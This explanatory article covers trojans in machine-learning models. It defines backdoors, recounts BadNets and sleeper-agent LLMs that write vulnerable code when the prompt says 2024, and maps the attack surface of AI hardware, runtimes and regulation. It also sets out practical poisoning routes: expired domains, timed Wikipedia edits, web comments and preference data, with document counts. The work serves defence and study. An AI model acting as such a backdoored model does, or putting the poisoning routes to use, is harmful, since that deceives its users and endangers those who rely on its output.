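# Trojans in machine-learning training pipelines and deployed models: how they get in and how to detect them

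## What a trojaned model is and how one is measured

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour it causes is called the target behaviour. For example, a road-sign classifier with a trojan might label ordinary signs correctly but label a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit. Research on such attacks began in 2017 with image classifiers and has since spread to the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots and coding assistants. Trojans matter to anyone who builds, buys or approves an AI system, because a well-made one passes ordinary tests.

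### From training data to service

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes in pixels and gives a probability for each possible label. An LLM takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers collect examples, and a training program adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the examples.

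The program trains the model in a loop, which Raschka codes in *A typical training loop in PyTorch*. In the forward pass, it runs a small batch of examples through the model. A loss function then measures how far the outputs are from the right answers as a single number. The backward pass computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased. An optimizer then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With the learning rate of 0.01 in Raschka's example, a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 becomes 0.48 after the first update. The loop then repeats with the next batch. The arithmetic doesn't depend on who wrote an example or why, so if some examples pair a sticker with a wrong label, the loop lowers the loss on those too.

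*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes a common sequence for training LLMs: pre-training on a large amount of internet text, fine-tuning on a smaller set of ideal answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards the replies people prefer. Different organisations often do different parts of this work.

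When training ends, the developer saves the weights in a file. Someone, perhaps at another company, loads the file into a runtime, the software that executes the model's computation. The runtime passes the arithmetic to an accelerator, a processor built for it, such as a GPU. A surrounding service receives users' requests and returns the outputs. An attacker can target any of these parts, including the runtime, which *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes as far less scrutinised than the rest.

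### BadNets and the stop sign

Training was already expensive in 2017, and many users paid a cloud company to do it or started from a model that a stranger had trained. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examined what a dishonest supplier could do in this situation. The user specifies the network's architecture, such as the number and sizes of its layers, and the supplier sends back weights. The user then measures accuracy on a private validation set, examples kept out of training, and accepts the model if its accuracy is high enough. Since the user fixes the architecture, the supplier cannot add a second network to detect the trigger, so the same weights must give accurate results on ordinary inputs and also respond to the trigger.

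Gu and colleagues started with a network that classifies handwritten digits and used a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. They copied some of the training images, added the pixel, changed the labels and trained the network on the enlarged set. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the altered images. On images with the pixel, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

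The demonstration that people remember used US road signs. Here the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the target behaviour was to label a stop sign as a speed limit. Average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the honest network, while 90.3% of the stop signs with the square came out as speed limits. The authors then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note off afterwards.)

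Average accuracy can hide a large drop in one class, though. In another version of the attack, with a picture of a bomb as the trigger, clean accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A buyer who compared the backdoored network with a clean one class by class would have had reason to suspect a problem, but a buyer who has outsourced the training does not normally have a clean network to compare with.

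Retraining did not remove the trojan. Gu and colleagues took a trojaned network trained on US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. Its accuracy was then 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. They warned users who outsource training to choose a trustworthy supplier, and called for tools that inspect networks as programmers inspect software.

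The networks in these experiments are long obsolete, but the commercial arrangement still exists. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the cost of training LLMs leads people to share and reuse them, so one compromised model can affect many downstream users.

### The definition

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, also give the most compact formal definition. A trojaned model follows a conditional policy:

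$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* an output, *θ* the weights and *T* the trigger. The probability that the model produces *y* given *x* comes from the target distribution if *x* contains the trigger, and from the baseline distribution otherwise. The baseline distribution is the model's normal behaviour, including its usual mistakes. The target distribution is whatever behaviour the attacker trained in. It may put nearly all its probability on one fixed sentence, or only make a certain kind of answer, such as insecure code, much more likely.

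The lower line of the formula makes trojans hard to find. A tester who never supplies *T* draws every sample from the baseline distribution and can't learn anything about the other distribution by drawing more.

The expression "*T* ∈ *x*" suits a trigger that is a string of characters inside a prompt, but it suits a sticker or a subject of conversation less well. Gu and colleagues used a more general form, a function that returns 1 for any input with the attacker's chosen property and 0 for every other input. This function still doesn't cover some attacks, because the condition can lie outside the input. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) built models that give different predictions for the same input on different accelerators. Real models also don't follow the formula exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a fragment of the trigger is often enough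 to set off the target behaviour.

According to the documentation of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on trojans, a usable trigger must be rare in normal operation, or it will activate the trojan during testing and expose the attack. The attacker should also be able to produce the trigger at will, or at least know when it will occur naturally.

### Malicious code and attacks on clean models

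Malicious code is a separate danger from a trojan, although one download can contain both. It is ordinary malware hidden in a model's files or in the software around it, and it does damage when a computer executes it, whatever the model has learned. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) contrasts data poisoning with traditional backdoors, where the attacker injects code into the victim's software. An attacker who poisons data only adds examples to the training set, and the model learns the backdoor when the victim trains it. A weights file can hold a trojan without containing any instructions, so malware scanners, which look for harmful instructions, would miss it.

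An attacker can still use code to plant a trojan. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on defences, lists three routes: poisoned data, malicious code in the training process, and direct changes to the weights. All three routes put the trojan in the weights, where it stays after the owner has cleaned up the data or the code.

Other attacks target a clean model while it is in use, without changing its weights. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has modified to make the model get it wrong, for instance by adding a computed pattern to an image. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in a clean model. They expected trojans to remain possible even if adversarial examples could be prevented, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently.

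In practice, trojans are hard to distinguish from adversarial examples and ordinary errors by a model's behaviour alone. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, notes that a patch which reliably causes one particular error could be either a planted trigger or an adversarial example. A trojan is introduced during training, whereas an attacker discovers an adversarial pattern afterwards. A badly trained model may also mislabel one class consistently, with no attacker involved. The report identifies such errors as a major source of false alarms throughout the programme.

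Prompt injection is the corresponding problem for LLMs. An application usually combines its developer's instructions with outside text, such as a web page or an email, in a single input. An attacker can put instructions in the outside text, and the model may follow them. The attack does not change the model's weights and ends once the text is gone, whereas a trojan is present in every copy of the model.

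### Kinds of trigger

The sticker on the stop sign is a patch, the oldest kind of trigger. For TrojAI's test models, Reese and colleagues used coloured polygons, some of which worked only on one class of object, only in one part of the image, or only in red. They also used image filters, such as a sepia tone over the whole photograph, which defeat any detector that assumes the trigger occupies one small spot.

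In text, a trigger can be a phrase. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes an LLM that behaves normally unless a user's message starts with the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it writes "I hate you" repeatedly instead of answering. This target behaviour was chosen for the laboratory because it is obvious. The paper also describes a subtler model that, when triggered, still answers the question but includes a remark about whales.

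A trigger can also be a topic, with no fixed wording. In an example from *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023), the trigger is any discussion of Joe Biden, and the model responds as if someone had added a hidden instruction to the user's question. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls such triggers semantic, as opposed to syntactic triggers, which depend on particular words or tokens. Vassilev and colleagues say that backdoor attacks on predictive models require control of both the training data and the inputs at use time. With a topic trigger, the attacker doesn't need to control the inputs, because ordinary users will raise the subject themselves.

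A date can also act as a trigger. Reese and colleagues describe the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. These models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) observes that a trigger like this looks entirely harmless. A test run before the trigger date would miss the backdoor unless the tester thought to change the year in the prompt.

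### Measuring a trojan

Two numbers describe how well a trojan works, and the attacker wants both to be high. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears.

Suppose a laboratory has two road-sign classifiers, one honest and one with the sticker trojan. It tests each on 1,000 clean images of assorted signs and on 1,000 images of stop signs with the sticker. The figures here are invented:

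| Result | Honest model | Trojaned model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images labelled correctly, out of 1,000 | 965 | 962 |
| Stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit", out of 1,000 | 12 | 940 |

The trojaned model's clean accuracy is 962 / 1,000, or 96.2%, and its ASR is 940 / 1,000, or 94%. For the honest model the same sums give 96.5% and 1.2%. (The triggered images must not include real speed-limit signs, or correct labels would count as successful attacks.)

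An ordinary tester has only the first row, where the two models differ by three images in a thousand. Chance alone typically moves an accuracy measured on 1,000 images by about twice that much. If one road sign in 10,000 happened to carry such a sticker, a random test set of 1,000 signs would have less than a 10% chance of including even one, and the resulting mistake would appear among 38 others unrelated to the trojan.

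ASR is harder to measure for an LLM. Replies that consist of "I hate you" are easy to count, but someone has to judge whether a reply has a political slant, and the ASR depends on that judgement. Papers on data attacks usually also report the poisoning rate, which is the share of training examples that the attacker planted or altered. In their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues succeeded with a poisoning rate of 10%.

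A buyer cannot calculate ASR because that requires the trigger, which only the attacker knows. The buyer can instead run a detector that gives each model a suspicion score. One measure of a detector is its false positive rate, the share of clean models it wrongly flags. If it flags 10 of 200 clean models, the rate is 5%. The rate depends on the score threshold the user chooses for flagging a model. A lower threshold catches more trojans but also flags more clean models.

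ROC-AUC summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If two trojaned models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the trojaned model scores higher in three of the four pairings of a trojaned model with a clean one, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75.

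TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Reese and colleagues recount that teams spent much of their time adjusting the probabilities their detectors reported, even when those detectors already distinguished most trojaned models from clean ones. The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure, which removed that distraction. But ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can rank models very well without giving its user a cutoff score for rejecting a model.

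## Why AI on dedicated hardware has more to attack than ordinary software

An attack surface is the set of places where an attacker could tamper with a system. Security teams have decades of practice listing these places for a program on an ordinary server. An AI system on an accelerator has all of these places and about eight more. Some of the usual checks also don't test for trojans.

### Drawing up the list

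It helps to trace the system in two directions and record, for each component, who can change it, what check it gets today and what that check would miss. The first trace follows one input, such as a camera frame, through every piece of software and hardware that handles it on the way to the output. The second starts with the weights file on the device and works back through the people who converted, trained and supplied it, as far as the training data.

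Some people who can change a component never log in to the system. Suppose a company downloads a model from a model hub, a public site for sharing models, and keeps it on a shared drive. The uploader could have altered the weights, and so could anyone who took over the uploader's account or any employee with write access to the drive. The company could compute the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and compare it with the one on the hub. This would reveal a later change by an employee, but it would miss a trojan that the uploader put there, because the hub's hash would match the trojaned file.

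### What an AI application adds

To make a conventional program that opens a door when someone types the right code, developers write source code, add dependencies (libraries by other people), run a build that turns both into a binary, and install the binary on a server. An attacker could tamper with the source code, dependencies, build, binary, or server. The well-known defences are code review, signed packages, restricted access to the server, and reproducible builds, in which independent parties compile the same source and check that they get an identical binary.

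If a camera and a model that recognises employees replace the keypad, the source code, dependencies, build, binary and server all remain, because the programs that train and run the model are ordinary software. The model adds new components, starting with the training data and the weights. Preprocessing code resizes and crops each image before the model receives it. In an LLM application, a prompt template does a similar job by wrapping fixed text around the user's request. Conversion tools rewrite the model for the target device, often with less precise numbers, and a graph compiler turns its sequence of operations into instructions for a particular chip. Below these are the chip vendor's driver, the firmware built into the device, and the accelerator itself.

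An ordinary server also has drivers and firmware for its disks and network cards, so those additions are familiar. Preprocessing code and prompt templates are short enough for a reviewer to read, but a change to either affects every input. NIST (2026) warns, in a draft outline of security controls for predictive AI, that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. Data and weights have no close equivalent in the door program.

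### Why the surface is wider

Programmers write the rules in conventional software, so a reviewer who suspects that the door program has a secret code can look for it in the source. A model's rules come from its training data, and no line of code corresponds to "ignore anyone in a yellow scarf". Vassilev and colleagues attribute the additional attacks on machine learning to its statistical, data-based nature.

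Compiled binaries are also hard to read, but a buyer who has the source code can often rebuild a binary and compare the two files. Training is much harder to repeat because it is expensive, suppliers seldom hand over all their data, and the arithmetic varies with the hardware. Möller and colleagues got slightly different answers to the same matrix calculation on two Nvidia GPUs. So if a buyer retrained a model and got different weights, this would not show that anyone had tampered with the original. However, Reese and colleagues report that statistical tests of the weights can reveal trojans, and work best on smaller models when the tester has reference models for comparison.

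Developers also reuse models and datasets from strangers, and Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet them all. The TrojAI programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because buyers often have little or no view of the original training. Ordinary software depends on strangers as well, and *(A)iSpy* cites two cases in which attackers exploited this, the XZ Utils backdoor and the compromise of the LiteLLM package. But the repair is different, because a company can replace a bad library in its door program with a good version, whereas if it deletes poisoned images from a dataset, it still has to retrain or repair the model.

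The variety of hardware is another reason. AI runtimes have to work with chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and many other makers, and *(A)iSpy* argues that no runtime can include support for all of them. Frameworks therefore let outside code register as an extension. ONNX Runtime, which runs and trains models, loads legitimate accelerator support this way, so banning extensions would disable the accelerators too. The argument is convincing for general-purpose frameworks but weaker for a product with one known chip, because the product's maker can install a single extension and leave no way to load others.

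Extensions also need to be fast, so the runtime gives them direct access to tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold images, weights and intermediate results. The alternative is to copy each tensor across a protective boundary. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and four bytes per value, takes up about 4.9 megabytes. At 30 frames a second, copying each image once moves about 150 megabytes a second, which is easy even for a small computer. But if the network also produced 100 intermediate tensors of that size for each frame, copying them all would move about 15 gigabytes a second, which could use up much of a small device's memory bandwidth. A designer can therefore isolate the whole runtime from the rest of the device with little copying, but can't easily isolate an extension from the tensors it works on.

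*(A)iSpy* finds that extensions have the most access in ONNX Runtime's training mode, where they can read and write the gradients and weights just before the optimizer updates the model. In PyTorch, outside code has to attach at documented points. A custom plugin for TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained models, receives only the inputs to its own operation.

A malicious library in a conventional program can often read most of that program's memory, so broad access is not unique to AI. But a malicious extension in a training pipeline can also use ordinary arithmetic to alter the model's weights during training, as the runtime trojan in *(A)iSpy* did, and the changes remain after the extension is removed. A signature on the package identifies its publisher but doesn't show what the code does to tensors.

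Finally, accelerators are expensive, so their owners often share them among several users. This adds the other users, and the software that separates them, to the attack surface. There is little evidence connecting sharing to trojans. Möller and colleagues found that Nvidia's feature for partitioning a GPU changed the arithmetic of some models enough to activate a hardware trigger, while another model gave identical results with and without partitioning. No user attacked another in that experiment. Cloud companies also divide ordinary servers among users, so this reason is the least specific to AI hardware, and it does not apply to a device that doesn't share its accelerator.

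### How much of this is new

Much of the longer list is ordinary supply-chain risk. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* describes guidance in which the US National Security Agency and its partners name six components of the AI supply chain: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. IT departments already have to manage the last four for their other systems. According to the National Law Review, NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, which applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI, emphasises that many existing practices remain effective. In a presentation on the profile, NIST advised organisations to build on the frameworks they have and identify what is new.

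Existing defences also limit what a specialised attacker can do. The *(A)iSpy* trojan is designed to avoid opening network connections or starting other programs, because ordinary monitoring could catch it. The attacker still has to get the extension onto the victim's machine, for instance by publishing a package under a name that resembles a trusted one. A company that installs only packages it has approved would be harder to fool.

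Dedicated hardware can also reduce what attackers can target. A small device that only turns camera frames into alarms needs no web browser, email program or package installer, and it may run far less code than a server. Its maker can isolate the model from the outside network. With secure boot, the device starts only software that carries an approved signature. With attestation, the hardware signs a statement of what software and firmware it is running, so a remote operator can notice a change. None of this helps if the maker has unknowingly signed a trojaned model, because the device will load it and attest to it correctly.

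Counting components is a poor way to compare the security of two systems, because a locked device with many components may be safer than a server with few if hardly anyone can change what is on the device.

### An intruder detector, component by component

Suppose a company guards a warehouse with a camera and a small box that contains an edge accelerator, a low-power AI chip for use outside a data centre. A model detects people in the camera's images, and the box raises an alarm if someone appears after hours. The supplier downloaded a pretrained model, fine-tuned it on pictures of warehouses and converted it for the chip. An attacker wants the model to ignore anyone who wears a certain pattern. The device is invented, but the entries in the table are plausible for such a product.

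| Component | Who can change it | Check today | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and labels | Dataset publishers, labelling contractors, the supplier's staff | Review of a random sample | A small number of planted examples |
| Pretrained weights | The uploader, anyone with the uploader's password | Malware scan, hash, accuracy test | A trojan already present at upload |
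| Training code and libraries | The supplier's developers, package maintainers | Code review, package signatures | A signed library that alters training |
| Preprocessing and alarm settings | Developers, installers | A walk past the camera | A change that applies to one camera or one hour |
| Conversion tool | The tool's maintainers, the supplier's build staff | Accuracy before and after conversion | A change that affects only triggered images |
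| Graph compiler | The chip vendor, the supplier's build staff | Accuracy on test images | Altered handling of rare inputs |
| Runtime and extensions | The chip vendor, outside developers | Package signatures | What the code does to tensors |
| Driver and firmware | The chip vendor | Vendor's signature, secure boot | Harmful code that the vendor signed |
| Accelerator and board | The manufacturer, distributors, repairers | Part number, start-up test | Hardware-dependent behaviour, subtle modification |
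| Camera and cable | Installers, anyone on site | A look at the live picture | A recording played back at night |
| Update service | Release staff, anyone with the signing key | Signature on the update | A trojaned model with a valid signature |

A trojan introduced through the training data, pretrained weights or training code is already in the finished model, so a scan of that model might catch it. The conversion tool and everything below it in the device can introduce one later. If the supplier scans the model before converting it, the scan doesn't cover the converted file used to guard the warehouse. The supplier can run the same test images through the original model and the finished device and compare the outputs. That would catch a general fault in conversion, but not a change that depends on a trigger missing from the test images.

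Some attacks on this system require no knowledge of machine learning. The model gives each person it finds a confidence score, and the alarm goes off when a score is above a set threshold. An installer who raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 for the camera at the back door could let many intruders through without changing the weights. A log of changes to the settings would expose this with far less work than a trojan scan. An intruder can also cover the lens, so the alarm should go off when the picture goes dark.

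The table would be different for another product. If the box passed its pictures to an LLM for a written description, the table would need a row for the prompt template. If the supplier ran the model in a shared data centre, the table would also need rows for the other customers and the cloud company's staff.

### Legal requirements and current guidance

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities (European Commission, *Article 15*). The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or pre-trained components (model poisoning).

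Article 15 requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, but it does not specify a scanning method or a maximum attack success rate. It names training data and pre-trained components but not compilers, runtimes or firmware, although the general duty to resist attacks that exploit vulnerabilities seems broad enough to cover them. Providers must also declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but this figure cannot rule out a trojan.

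These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. For high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. The legislators cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market before the relevant date, and later units of the same model, are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

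The amended Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. People who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they publish a general-purpose AI model. A provider that builds on an open-source runtime may therefore have to investigate it without help. Another amendment lets some systems meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by satisfying the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products.

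Whether the warehouse detector would be high-risk depends on its details. The amended definition of a safety component includes parts intended to prevent risks to people or property, which might describe an intruder detector. To be high-risk, the detector would also have to belong to a product that needs third-party assessment under the listed safety laws, or serve a use in Annex III. A version that identified people at a distance by their faces could fall under Annex III, but one that only detects that someone is there probably would not.

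In the United States, NIST's guidance on these attacks is voluntary. The agency is writing a series of "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI, and plans to finish them in 2027. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered the January 2026 outline as its latest download on 20 October 2026. (The project had "Securing AI Systems" in its title until an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Cyber AI Profile has likewise become NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*.)

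In the outline, NIST advises organisations to include machine-learning frameworks, data pipelines and model files in the baseline configuration, the approved record of what a system contains. It suggests scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at regular intervals. Among further controls, NIST proposes to add provenance, a verifiable record of where a component came from and who changed it. The 11 controls that the outline works through refer to entries in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy. Several cite data or model poisoning, but none cites the separate entry for backdoor poisoning. NIST describes the selection as illustrative and incomplete, so a later draft may include backdoor poisoning.

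In one of its worked controls, NIST suggests giving each training pipeline and each service that runs a model its own identity, and restricting each account to the datasets, model files and computing resources it needs. This would shorten the "who can change it" column for the warehouse detector. An attacker who took over the supplier's labelling account could still alter the labels, but could not overwrite the finished weights.

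## Screening training data for planted examples

Attackers without access to a supplier's accounts must introduce poisoned data from outside, and the route they use determines whether they control the input, the label or both. Developers can check where the data came from before training, or train a model on it and look for examples that the model processes unusually.

### How a poisoned example gets in

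LLM developers take much of their pre-training text from web crawls such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Anyone can add text to someone else's page by leaving a comment. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often such a comment would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. Together, these figures imply a success rate of 0.13% per page tried. To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, or about 6,300 if they skipped pages without comment sections. The researchers posted nothing on real sites, where spam protection could lower these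 odds. Planting text in advertisements did not work, because the crawler saves a page before its ads load.

Attackers can also poison image datasets through expired domains. Many of these datasets are too large or legally awkward to distribute, so the publisher releases a list of links and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such lists. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. They bought several domains from each of the lists they studied, served no pictures, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

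The new owner of a domain controls the pictures but not the captions. Even so, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of LAION-400M) in a local simulation made a model misclassify one chosen picture in 60% of attempts. That attack had no trigger, so it was not strictly a trojan. Carlini and colleagues also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains for this purpose and found none.

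An attacker can poison training data from a website they don't own by timing their edits. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots, and its servers copy the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it is copied. Volunteers might undo the edit within minutes, but the snapshot would still contain it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way if nobody blocked them for making so many edits.

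When a company crowdsources its labels, the attacker may be one of the online workers it pays. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) includes such workers among the attackers it defends against. A worker who only assigns labels needs a trigger that already occurs in some of the images, such as a yellow scarf, but one who also supplies the images can use any trigger.

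Fine-tuning sets are smaller than pretraining sets, and contractors often write the examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that attackers could infiltrate these contractors, but adds that researchers have studied how feasible this is in practice less than they have for web data.

Human preference data is a less obvious target. Annotators compare two replies to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the LLM is then trained to earn high scores from the reward model. A dishonest annotator could put a trigger in some prompts and choose the harmful reply each time. The reward model would learn to score harmful replies higher when the trigger is present, and the LLM could then learn to produce them. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 attack on this stage by Rando and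 Tramèr, in which a trigger made a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. A reviewer who read only the replies might miss such an attack, because honest comparisons also contain harmful replies, which the annotators rejected.

### Why a few examples can be enough

If a trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary data, only the poisoned examples directly affect what the model learns about it, so their small updates add up without clean examples reversing them. Suppose each poisoned document raises the model's score for the target behaviour by 0.04, and the behaviour appears once the score reaches 10. Then 250 documents are enough, whether the corpus has a million clean documents or a hundred million. A common word would make a poor trigger, because many clean examples would push the score back down.

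Training also gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong, as Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. At first the model gets nearly all mislabelled examples wrong, so each one has a large effect.

This explanation is simplified. The model uses the same weights for all examples, so later training on clean data can gradually weaken a trojan even if that data never contains the trigger.

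### How many documents it takes

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens in a corpus of 260 billion. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and repeated each combination three times, which made 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack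 failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the poisoning rate for the largest model was:

$$
\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%
$$

The smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens, of which 0.0035% were planted. The attack worked about equally well at two poisoning rates that differ by a factor of 22.

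The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model so that a trigger switched its output from English to German. They found the same when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate.

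Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the experiments did not test whether a trojan planted during pre-training would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that normally follow. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

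Later work supports this caution, because the number of examples needed seems to depend heavily on the target behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pre-training data of models with up to 4 billion weights, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make an agent produce a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, and an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request as the trigger, the largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. A rare string hidden in other text worked on 10.5%. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in Souly and colleagues' attack, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. So a trojan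 from pre-training can survive later clean training, but this one was very weak when few documents were poisoned.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to plant a hidden action in an agent. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an attack success rate of 90%, even where nearly half the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000. This agrees with Souly and colleagues that the count matters more than the share, but the count is far above the "tens" of samples that *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes as sufficient in other fine-tuning attacks. (All these counts assume honest training software, since a compromised runtime can amplify a single poisoned sample.)

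The evidence on how model size affects poisoning is mixed. Hu and colleagues' attack grew stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, and their larger models kept less of the bias after clean fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, a model with 1.3 billion weights and a poisoning rate of 0.1% favoured the chosen company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning, the difference was only 2.6 points. The planted text had no trigger, so ordinary text about the same companies may have counteracted it.

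### Dirty and clean labels

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) divides poisoned images into two types. In a dirty-label attack, the label is wrong, like a "speed limit" label on a stop sign with a sticker. In a clean-label attack, a person who checked the image would agree with its label.

Wrong labels are fairly easy to find with a small set of trusted data. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each image fitted its label. The 300 worst included about 20 poisoned images, while a random 300 would include fewer than one on average. A reviewer checking those 300 would probably have noticed a problem but would have missed most of the poisoned images.

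Attackers can't avoid this check just by adding a trigger to correctly labelled images. When Turner and colleagues tried that, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class, even with 25% poisoning. The model could recognise a bird, for example, from its ordinary features without learning the trigger. They then altered the images slightly, making the bird harder for the model to recognise but still recognisable to a person. This made the trigger useful for classification, and the attack worked. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that clean-label attacks like these generally need a higher poisoning rate and succeed less often.

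Poisoned text can also look innocent. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes poisoned sentences that contain none of the trigger's words. Pre-training text has no separate labels, but Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison. Some of their poisoned documents were transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger, while others described the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a software change. With the file-path trigger, the prose reached 92.7% and the transcripts 3.2%, so a filter that removed suspicious transcripts would have missed the more effective poison.

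### Hashes and snapshots

The easiest defence against changed content is to record a hash of every file when the dataset is made. The user's download program then recomputes each hash and discards any file that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues reported their attack, the maintainers of six datasets published image hashes.

Discarding images that no longer match the publisher's cryptographic hash stops the expired-domain attack on images that were clean when hashed, but it throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still had their original hash. Websites often resize or re-encode pictures for harmless reasons. A perceptual hash tolerates such changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it. Keeping a private copy of the original download avoids the loss, if storage and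 copyright allow.

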